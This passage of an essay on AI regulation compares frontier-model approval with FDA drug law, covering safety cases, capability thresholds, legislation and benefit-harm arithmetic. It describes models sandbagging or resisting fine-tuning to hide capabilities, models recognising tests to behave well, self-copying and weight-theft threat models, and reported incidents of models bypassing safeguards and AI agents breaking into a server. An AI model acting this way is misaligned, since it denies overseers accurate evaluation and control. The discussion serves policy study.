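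Some of these harms would also be permanent. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can copy the weights and pass them on, so the developer cannot take the model back, as the FDA eventually did with Panalba, or switch it off, as a hospital can with a sepsis model that doesn't work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers need to think further ahead before releasing such a model.

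Ordinary experience with a product also provides little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's model against thousands of sepsis cases. A company whose model could help cause a disaster would have no cases to check until the disaster happened, and its sales before then would not reveal the danger.

These are good reasons to look for hazards if a government can look for only one thing. They don't show that the market catches useless products. They also apply only when the hazard is a real possibility, so nobody needs to test a meeting scheduler for the ability to design a pathogen.

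### Arguing that a model is safe

A trial can show that a drug has a benefit, but not that an AI model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a target that a developer might set, such as a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. A developer who released the model and waited would need about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% confident of having met the target.

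One proposal is for developers to write safety cases, as companies already do in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Engineers adopted the method after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said that following fixed design rules did not make companies think hard enough about what could go wrong. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so the developer has the burden of proof, as a drug company does.

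According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases create false confidence, because a reviewer can easily overlook a danger that the developer left out. To counter this, Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides. As a partial model, they point to the FDA's advisory committees, where outside experts debate a product largely in public and then vote.

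A developer could use four kinds of argument in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues illustrate them with the reasons one might give for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not capable enough to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards | The robber is an infant |
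| Control | The model might be capable of causing the harm, but safeguards such as monitoring prevent it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe | The head of the security firm says so |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. Nearly all the practical work so far has been on inability and control arguments. Inability is the simplest to explain, and when Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers mostly relied on it, whether or not they stated it explicitly.

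### The inability argument

To make an inability argument, a developer first asks a red team to list the ways a user, or the model acting alone, could cause a given harm if nothing restricted the model. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for complete instructions for making a biological weapon.

Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks. A proxy task is a safe, testable task chosen so that a model that fails it could not cause the real harm. Clymer and colleagues give these examples:

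| Harm | How it could happen | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a biological weapon | A chatbot gives them detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly |
| AI systems acquire destructive power by themselves | They copy themselves across the internet and earn money | Open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, without help |
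| AI systems steal the weights of a more powerful and hostile model | They break into the developer's servers over the network | Find weaknesses in a login system, given a list of relevant information |

All three tasks are much easier than the harms they stand for, so failing one is strong evidence that a model cannot help cause the harm, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. A model that cannot answer basic questions about bioweapons surely cannot guide a terrorist through the whole job. A model that can answer them may still be of no use to the terrorist, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

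The developer then has to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task only because the tester phrased the request badly. A more advanced model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best available check. The testers carry out the task themselves and train the model on records of how they did it. If the model still fails, it probably cannot do the task, at least by that method. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, is weaker evidence of inability, because the training has nothing to reward if the model never happens to find a successful approach.

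When a model fails at a dangerous task after fine-tuning, the developer must show that the model really cannot do it. The testers' demonstrations might have been too few or too similar, or might have left out a method the model could have used. The training might have gone wrong, or a very advanced model might have resisted it to hide what it can do. According to Clymer and colleagues, researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability.

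The model must also keep failing at dangerous tasks for as long as it is in use. It might learn from its conversations with users, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. Programmers also keep improving scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through a problem in stages. A developer that has kept the weights secure can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but one that has published them needs a margin of safety from the start. It could show, for example, that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task, so that moderate improvements would not make it dangerous.

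This requires the red team to be roughly as good at finding dangerous methods as the people who might misuse the model. Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some methods. The developer therefore has to work out who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how determined they would be.

Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as strong for weak models such as GPT-2, an early language model that could barely write a coherent page. They do not expect it to hold for very capable ones. A model that could do half of the economically valuable mental work in a large country could probably also do some of the dangerous tasks. The argument therefore becomes harder to sustain as developers make models more useful, and they have already had to give it up for some models.

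### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, developed the argument in detail for one hazard. The developer aims to show that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They don't attach a probability to this objective because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk. They are more cautious than Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch includes a figure of one in ten million.

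The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from new kinds that AI might make possible. It can list and test for the familiar ones, but for the new ones it can only monitor what happens after release, promise to revise the safety case if something changes, and prepare to take the model offline in an emergency.

For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an attacker with some technical background but no security expertise wants to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs critical national infrastructure. The risk is unacceptable if the AI model lets the attacker perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer must cover at least the easiest attacks. The reasoning is that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same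 tasks are difficult for AI models and people, which is not always true.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to measure how people at each skill level perform without the model. Suppose non-experts with an internet connection solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who also have the model still solve fewer than 40%, the model has not raised them to the apprentices' level.

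The developer runs these exercises in several settings. In a human uplift study, people work on them with the model's help. This shows directly whether the model helps a beginner, but it is expensive, and paid volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals. In an automated evaluation, the model works alone or with occasional hints. This tests the threat from an attacker who builds an AI agent more skilled than he is. How much elicitation testers should do depends on the attacker. Good prompts may be enough to represent an amateur, but to represent a hostile state, testers should add tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and keep going until further effort brings little improvement.

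Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", conditions under which the evidence would no longer support the conclusion. The main ones are:

- The developer wants to release the model and chooses exercises that it does badly.
- Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer does not test for them.
- A hostile state has better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software weaknesses, and gets more out of the model than they did.
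- Users discover better ways of running the model and keep them to themselves.
- A new kind of attack does its damage before anyone notices it, or involves copies of an open model that the developer cannot monitor.
- The developer learns that the model is dangerous but is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

Independent reviewers can check whether the exercises were a fair choice, and a cautious pass mark allows for later improvements. But a developer's willingness to withdraw a profitable product depends on its incentives, which capture-the-flag scores don't measure.

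The template also treats each claim as true once the developer has supported it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach a probability to each claim. If an argument needs ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

They leave benefits out of the analysis. They agree that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how much good AI systems do, but they assume someone else has already weighed this and set the level. That is reasonable when tests show that a model falls far short of dangerous capabilities, because a reviewer can accept a negligible risk without knowing how useful the model is. It is less reasonable once a model is capable enough to be dangerous and the developer relies on safeguards that will sometimes fail. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and that depends on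 the benefit, as Lasagna argued about drugs.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

The leading developers use similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. A typical framework lists some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. From that point the company must rely on safeguards, because it can no longer rely on the model being unable to cause the harm.

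OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice with only a basic technical background in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold is for models that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and these require safeguards during development as well.

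The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public.

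Clymer and colleagues describe a commitment in the 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. They turn this into a short argument that the model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if Anthropic has secured the weights and monitors what the model does on the company's servers.

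In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to center on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's change shows the main weakness of these policies as a form of proof. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a drug company doesn't get to decide how strong its evidence must be. Buhl and colleagues argue that to make a safety case, a developer must explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release, as well as show that it followed its framework.

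### What the laws require

The company policies would matter less if the law set the standard. California's SB 1047 came close to doing so in 2024. Clymer and colleagues quote an early version of the bill, which called for a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". This is a clear example of hazard exclusion, which means evidence meant to show that a model cannot cause, or help cause, a specified severe harm. Legislators softened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The laws passed since then mostly require developers to look for hazards, manage them and disclose what they found.

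The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models by standardised methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

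A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must draw out a model's capabilities well enough in testing to avoid underestimating them, and must allow for the possibility that the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They must also define tiers of risk in advance, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, they send the European Commission a report explaining that judgement.

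The signatory makes the judgement itself and does not have to wait for the Commission to agree. The Commission can later demand more information, impose fines or order a company to withdraw a model. Under a similar rule for drugs, a company would have to write an application but could start selling without approval.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons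 of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

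None of these three laws requires developers to show that a frontier model benefits anyone. SB 53 requires developers to publish the model's intended uses, and the AI Act requires them to document the tasks it is meant to perform, but neither requires evidence that the model does these things well. The AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems will apply when a company builds a hiring tool or a medical device on a general-purpose model, but Article 55 has no equivalent for the model itself.

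### Proposals for a gatekeeper

In June 2026 the American government showed it could stop a frontier model without any of these laws. According to the South African news site TechCentral, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or protocol.

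Any programmer might have made this request to find and repair flaws in software, but an attacker could exploit the same flaws. A hazard test would have revealed the model's ability to find them before launch, but someone would still have had to decide whether that was a reason to withhold the model.

About a month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to make such decisions more predictable. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, funded by Wall Street firms, that polices them under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, and most of its board members would be independent technical experts. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and deception or autonomous action. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.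 Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, including foreign models and those with public weights. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. In its compulsory stage, the plan would resemble the 1962 rule that a company may not sell a drug without approval, except that approval would concern only hazards. Drug companies run their own trials and the FDA reviews the results, whereas the body Hassabis proposes would run the tests itself. Developers could then no longer choose tests that their models are bad at, although the body would still depend on the industry for money.

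Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in an essay in June for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would not depend on the companies' consent, but it could not simply copy aviation's methods. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification and can then check that it meets it. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. They may discover more after release, and a model may change without notice to the companies that build on it. An aviation-style agency would therefore need to keep testing models after approving them.

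Several governments have called for something similar at the international level. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (21 September 2026), 22 political leaders said that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also asked United Nations members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

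By November, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, Finland's president and 32 other countries were supporting a plan for mandatory testing, apparently the one in the September statement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, had backed it in an interview with the *Guardian*. But the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not create a compulsory testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

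France led a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed in November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and make sure they can shut the models down.

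BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies signed the declaration, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. The United States and China did not sign either. The commitments are voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he did not object to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

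## The case for approval only when benefits exceed harms

The gatekeepers that Hassabis and Amodei proposed would check a model for dangers and let the market judge its benefits. Others want a regulator to weigh both and allow a release only if the developer shows that the model's expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

This is Lasagna's view of drugs applied to AI, and it also changes what a regulator risks by refusing approval. If officials examine only hazards, a refusal never looks like a mistake. Emilia Javorsky makes this complaint about drug regulation in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, and thinks regulators have become too cautious, partly because a bad approval brings political trouble. Javorsky is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. An official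 who has to write down a model's benefits at least has a record of what people would lose if it were refused.

### Hinton's two versions

Geoffrey Hinton wants companies to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model "does more good than harm" before they release it, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He made the demand in a *Guardian* interview that Libnanews' *AI* dates to 3 November 2026.

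A month earlier he seemed to want something narrower. He told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI companies should have to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea had come up at a closed-door briefing for US senators that he had just attended.

Hinton may not have changed his mind, because the word "safe" comes from reporters. In the remarks Entrepreneur quotes, he says only that a drug company has to "convince the FDA", which takes about $1 billion of work, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". He doesn't say what the company has to convince the FDA of. Financial Express also summarises his proposal as a safety test, but adds that drug makers must generally supply evidence of effectiveness too.

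As laws, the two versions would still lead to different decisions. A regulator who considered only safety could approve a useless model with a very small risk but would have to refuse a very useful one with a moderate risk. A regulator who weighed benefits against harms could refuse the first and approve the second.

Hinton told the *Guardian* that the big technology companies want to release their products and face lawsuits later, which is how he says the world treated thalidomide. The drug also shows why any weighing of benefits against harms has to include people who never chose to use the product. Thalidomide worked as a sedative for the women who took it, but the worst injuries were to their children. A trial that measured only adults' sleep and side effects could easily have shown more benefit than harm.

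### Marcus and preflight testing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has argued for a similar rule since 2023. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he recalls proposing "preflight testing" in his Senate testimony that year, when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for his most urgent recommendation. He proposed it again in an essay and a book. He wanted the tests to be mandatory for models deployed on a large scale, transparent, and independent if possible, and suggested modelling them on the way the FDA weighs a drug's costs and benefits.

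Marcus says the Senate seemed receptive but did nothing. By his account, Anthropic's Mythos models led the White House to introduce some testing in 2026, but it was less open, independent and broad than he wanted, and not mandatory enough. He was delighted when Hassabis proposed a standards body. That body would test for dangerous abilities, so it would assess only the harms, not the benefits, in the analysis Marcus had asked for.

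A commenter under his post argued that publishing the tests in advance would let developers train their models to recognise a test and behave well during it, as Volkswagen did with its cars and emissions tests. Secret tests would avoid this but make it harder for outsiders to check the regulator's work. The problem is less serious when testing for benefits, because researchers can measure them in the people who use the model, for example by counting how many patients recover, and a model can't fake those results by recognising the test.

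### A licensing scheme that leaves out efficacy

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how such a regulator would work, which neither Hinton nor Marcus has done. It sets out a scheme of approval regulation, in which a company needs a regulator's consent to sell a product, and sometimes even to develop it. The scheme would cover any model that its developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computation.

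| Stage | What the company provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how its abilities will develop, and safety and security measures | Checks the measures and authorises training |
| During training | A plan of experiments to meet each requirement | Monitors the training and lists the requirements for legal release |
| After training | The results of the experiments | Checks them against the list and, if the model passes, sets the conditions of release |
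| After release | Continuing safety and security measures | Holds the company to the conditions |

The evidence at each stage concerns safety and security. *Certified Safe* tells the history of American drug law, including the 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective, but defines approval as a decision based on experiments that demonstrate a product's safety. It takes its procedure mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Leaving out effectiveness does little harm in aviation because airlines can easily tell whether a plane does its job, but buyers of a hiring tool or a sepsis model can't so easily tell whether it works.

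A regulator could add efficacy to the list, for instance by requiring a controlled trial of the model's main use, but that still wouldn't weigh benefits against harms. A model must meet every item on a list to pass, whereas weighing lets a large benefit make up for a moderate risk. This is why regulators approve cancer drugs with severe side effects, even though those drugs would fail any list with a strict limit on side effects.

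One advantage of the scheme over a benefit test at release is that it begins before training. Thieves can steal a model while its developer is still working on it, and the developer can use it internally without telling the regulator. *Certified Safe* counts such unapproved use among the main difficulties of enforcement. The AI agents that broke into a Hugging Face server in 2026 were working on a task for OpenAI, and no decision about a public release would have stopped them. Nobody can test a model's benefits before the model exists, so at that stage the regulator can weigh only a forecast of them against the risk.

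### The arithmetic for a drug and for a model

Suppose a new drug saves the lives of ten out of every 1,000 patients who take it and kills one who would otherwise have survived. The net gain is nine lives, so a regulator could reasonably approve the drug.

Very little in this calculation is open to dispute. The benefit and the harm are both measured in deaths, so nobody has to convert one into the other. A large enough controlled trial can measure both rates. If the trial undercounted the deaths caused by the drug and the true rate was five in 1,000, the drug would still save twice as many patients as it killed. The same patients face the risk and stand to benefit. Each has a 1% chance of being saved and a 0.1% chance of being killed, and anyone who dislikes those odds can refuse the drug.

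Now suppose that an AI model saves 1,000 of its users a year by spotting illnesses early, and harms none of them. Each year, however, there is some chance that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million strangers. The expected number of deaths is that chance multiplied by a million:

| Chance of an epidemic each year | Expected deaths each year | Lives saved each year | Balance |
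|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 saved |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 lost |

The decision now depends almost entirely on the left-hand column, which no trial can fill in. Ten years without an epidemic would be little evidence, because that outcome is about 90% likely if the annual chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100 and 99.9% likely if it is 1 in 10,000.

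People who estimate such chances disagree enormously. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a few decades at 10–20%, which he acknowledges is a personal estimate, according to Financial Express. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the figure. In an interview described by the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, he said that it was not based on science or research, and that it did not become scientific because a scientist said it. His criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a reassuringly low figure that nobody has measured. Both men were also talking about AI in general, whereas a regulator would need a number for one model and an estimate of how much that model adds to the danger from those already on sale.

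The benefit also depends on what the new model is compared with. If an older model would have saved 900 of the 1,000 users anyway, the new one saves only 100 more, and the chance of an epidemic at which its expected harms equal its benefits falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But if the older model would have been just as useful to the attacker, the new one may add almost no risk. Javorsky writes that a company wins FDA approval by showing that its drug is at least as good as others on the market. That overstates the law, which often accepts a comparison with a placebo. But her standard may make more sense for AI, since the realistic alternative to a new model is usually last year's model.

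People who agreed on every number might still disagree on the decision. In the middle row of the table, the expected deaths equal the lives saved, so a regulator who cares only about averages would be indifferent. But averages describe the outcome well only if losses and gains can even out over time. Hinton argues that some losses would be final, saying in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". After such a catastrophe, there would be no later years in which benefits could offset the loss.

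Hinton also says nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But a passenger can stay off the bus, and takes the risk to get somewhere. The strangers in the example are more like pedestrians on the bus's route, who have no say in whether it runs. Societies allow drivers and airlines to impose some risk on people who never agreed to it, so lack of consent alone can't decide whether a risk is acceptable. However, most pedestrians also ride buses, and any one bus adds only a tiny risk.

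The change from patients to strangers gives the regulator a new option, which is to restrict who can use the model. Limiting a drug's sale doesn't improve its ratio of lives saved to deaths, because both rise in proportion to the number of patients. But a single attacker is enough to start the epidemic, and the regulator can try to keep the model away from attackers. Suppose only hospitals may use the model, and it then saves 600 people a year while the chance of an epidemic drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 50, so a model that only broke even before now saves 550 more people than it is expected to kill. The conditions of release in *Certified Safe* could include such a restriction.

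### Adding up the benefits

The example makes benefits look easier to measure than they are, because its model does only one thing. A real chatbot drafts letters, explains chemistry, writes software and keeps lonely people company, and nobody knows how to add up the value of all that. People also disagree about which uses are benefits. According to Huxiu, Hinton thinks AI can be a powerful teaching tool, but also that students who rely on it for answers will lose the ability to reason for themselves. An hour saved on homework could therefore count as a benefit or a harm.

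An AI regulator could do as the FDA does and look only at the uses on the label. The developer would choose a few important uses and test the model in trials of each. If the benefits shown in those trials exceeded the model's expected harm, the regulator could approve it without estimating the benefits of its other uses.

A developer may choose which benefits to prove, but the regulator has to consider every serious harm it can think of, because an attacker won't keep to the stated uses. Libnanews points out that a model that only writes text can do different things from one that acts through software. The regulator would therefore have to judge a particular version with particular tools, and reassess it when the developer added new tools.

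Comparing a few proven benefits with all the foreseeable harms would sometimes give the wrong answer. A model that saves 100 million people ten minutes a week may do much good that would not show up in a trial of any single use. Its developer would do best to keep the risk low enough for even a modest proven benefit to exceed it.

### Using large promises to excuse large risks

People who worry most about catastrophe distrust the whole approach for a different reason. Once benefits count, a company can justify almost any danger by promising enough. Suppose the developer in the example claims that its model will also help to cure a cancer and so save 500,000 people a year. On paper, the model would pass even if the chance of an epidemic were 1 in 3 every year. Javorsky notes that AI companies already promise to cure cancer, end poverty and solve climate change, with promises that are "notably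 light on specifics". A developer couldn't make this argument under Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, because it leaves benefits out.

Hinton's insistence on statistical evidence deals with part of the problem. A regulator could count only the benefits that a developer has demonstrated, as the FDA does, but also count harms that are merely plausible. The promised cancer cure would not count until somebody had evidence of it. A developer that made the promise sincerely could gather that evidence by giving the model to a limited group of cancer researchers, much as a drug company tests a medicine on a few patients before it is allowed to sell it to everyone.

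A model may still have both a large proven benefit and a real chance of causing disaster. One way to handle such a model is to set a fixed limit on the risk to outsiders, however large the benefit, and to weigh benefits against harms only if the risk is below that limit. Javorsky thinks no frontier system will be free of risk and wants society to decide how much risk it will accept.

A ceiling can also lead to more deaths. Suppose the regulator sets it at one in ten million a year, and the chance that the medical model leads to an epidemic is 1 in 100,000. The model would be expected to kill ten people a year and save 1,000, but the regulator must still refuse it. Anyone who defends that refusal has to believe that the strangers' lack of consent, or the fact that a catastrophe can't be undone, matters more than the expected net saving of 990 lives a year.

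## The case against requiring proof before release

Opponents of requiring proof would let developers release AI systems without first showing that the systems work or are safe, and would leave customers, courts and insurers to deal with the bad ones. Their argument starts with the people harmed when a regulator refuses a useful system. If the regulator refused that medical model, 1,000 people a year would die of illnesses it would have caught. Nobody would blame the regulator, because the illness would be recorded as the cause of death.

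Anyone who must approve a product before its sale can make two mistakes: approving a bad product or holding back a good one. Suppose that 100 products come up for review, 80 of them good and 20 bad. A lenient test passes 76 of the good ones and 10 of the bad. A strict test passes 56 of the good ones and two of the bad. Switching to the strict test stops eight more bad products but also blocks 20 more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad product does, on average, more than two and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. A more accurate test could reduce both errors, but it would usually take longer, which would delay the benefits of good products.

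The public sees the harm from approving a dangerous drug far more easily than the harm from delaying a useful one. Doctors traced thalidomide's victims one by one, but a patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval looks like any other patient with the disease. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the market, but officials can't expect a medal for approving a good drug a year early. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist David Seidman quotes an American Medical Association spokesman who thought that long trials of a valuable drug might lead to more deaths than full knowledge of its side effects would prevent.

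### What drug buyers lost after 1962

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to count the hidden losses. It compared the flow of new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments, focusing on new chemical entities, which are drugs made from a single chemical that no company had sold before.

| New drugs per year | 1951–62 | 1963–70 |
|---|---|---|
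| New chemical entities | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ones | 297.9 | 94.4 |

Peltzman estimated how many new chemicals would have been introduced without the law by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation predicted each year's number from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

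The gap would be good news if all the missing drugs were worthless, but Peltzman concluded that buyers had wasted very little on new drugs before 1962. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, they would have found out and prescribed the new drugs less. New chemicals launched in 1960–62 held on average 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch, and their prices fell only slightly compared with those of older drugs.

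He then estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. The loss from having fewer new drugs came to $300–400 million a year, and weaker price competition cost buyers about $50 million more. As a check, he went through the American Medical Association's drug reviews and counted a drug as wasteful if the reviewers doubted its value or it had a cheaper equivalent. Even by that harsh standard, the law saved only $100–150 million a year, and he cut this figure by more than half because doctors gradually give up bad drugs. Overall, he thought the law was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

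Peltzman warned against taking these figures too literally and said his method could not handle unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which matter most in an argument about catastrophe. He examined those drugs separately and found that they made the loss larger, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative.

### How much of the fall the law caused

Drug innovation was already falling when Congress passed the amendments. Companies introduced 63 new chemicals in 1959 and 27 in the low year just before the amendments. Peltzman's equation attributes nearly all of that drop to changes in the market, but it also predicts a recovery that did not happen.

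Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's equation accounts only for demand. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made both companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of the law. Safety testing had also become more elaborate and expensive. Peltzman's method attributes any effects of these changes to the amendments.

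Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes of the decline. British companies worked with the same science and had lived through thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States, so much of the American decline would probably have happened without the law. After allowing for the British trend, Grabowski and his colleagues estimated that regulation had still multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3 over the decade after the amendments.

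That estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It assumes that regulation caused none of the British decline, although Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963 and many British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind. British productivity fell by more than half in the early 1970s, around the time Britain brought in its own efficacy rule.

New drugs also took longer to reach American patients. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures used by Grabowski and his colleagues. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. He also reports that the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found the United States well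 behind. Seidman notes that whether this was bad for Americans depends on how useful the missing drugs were. Wardell argued that some of them had clear benefits.

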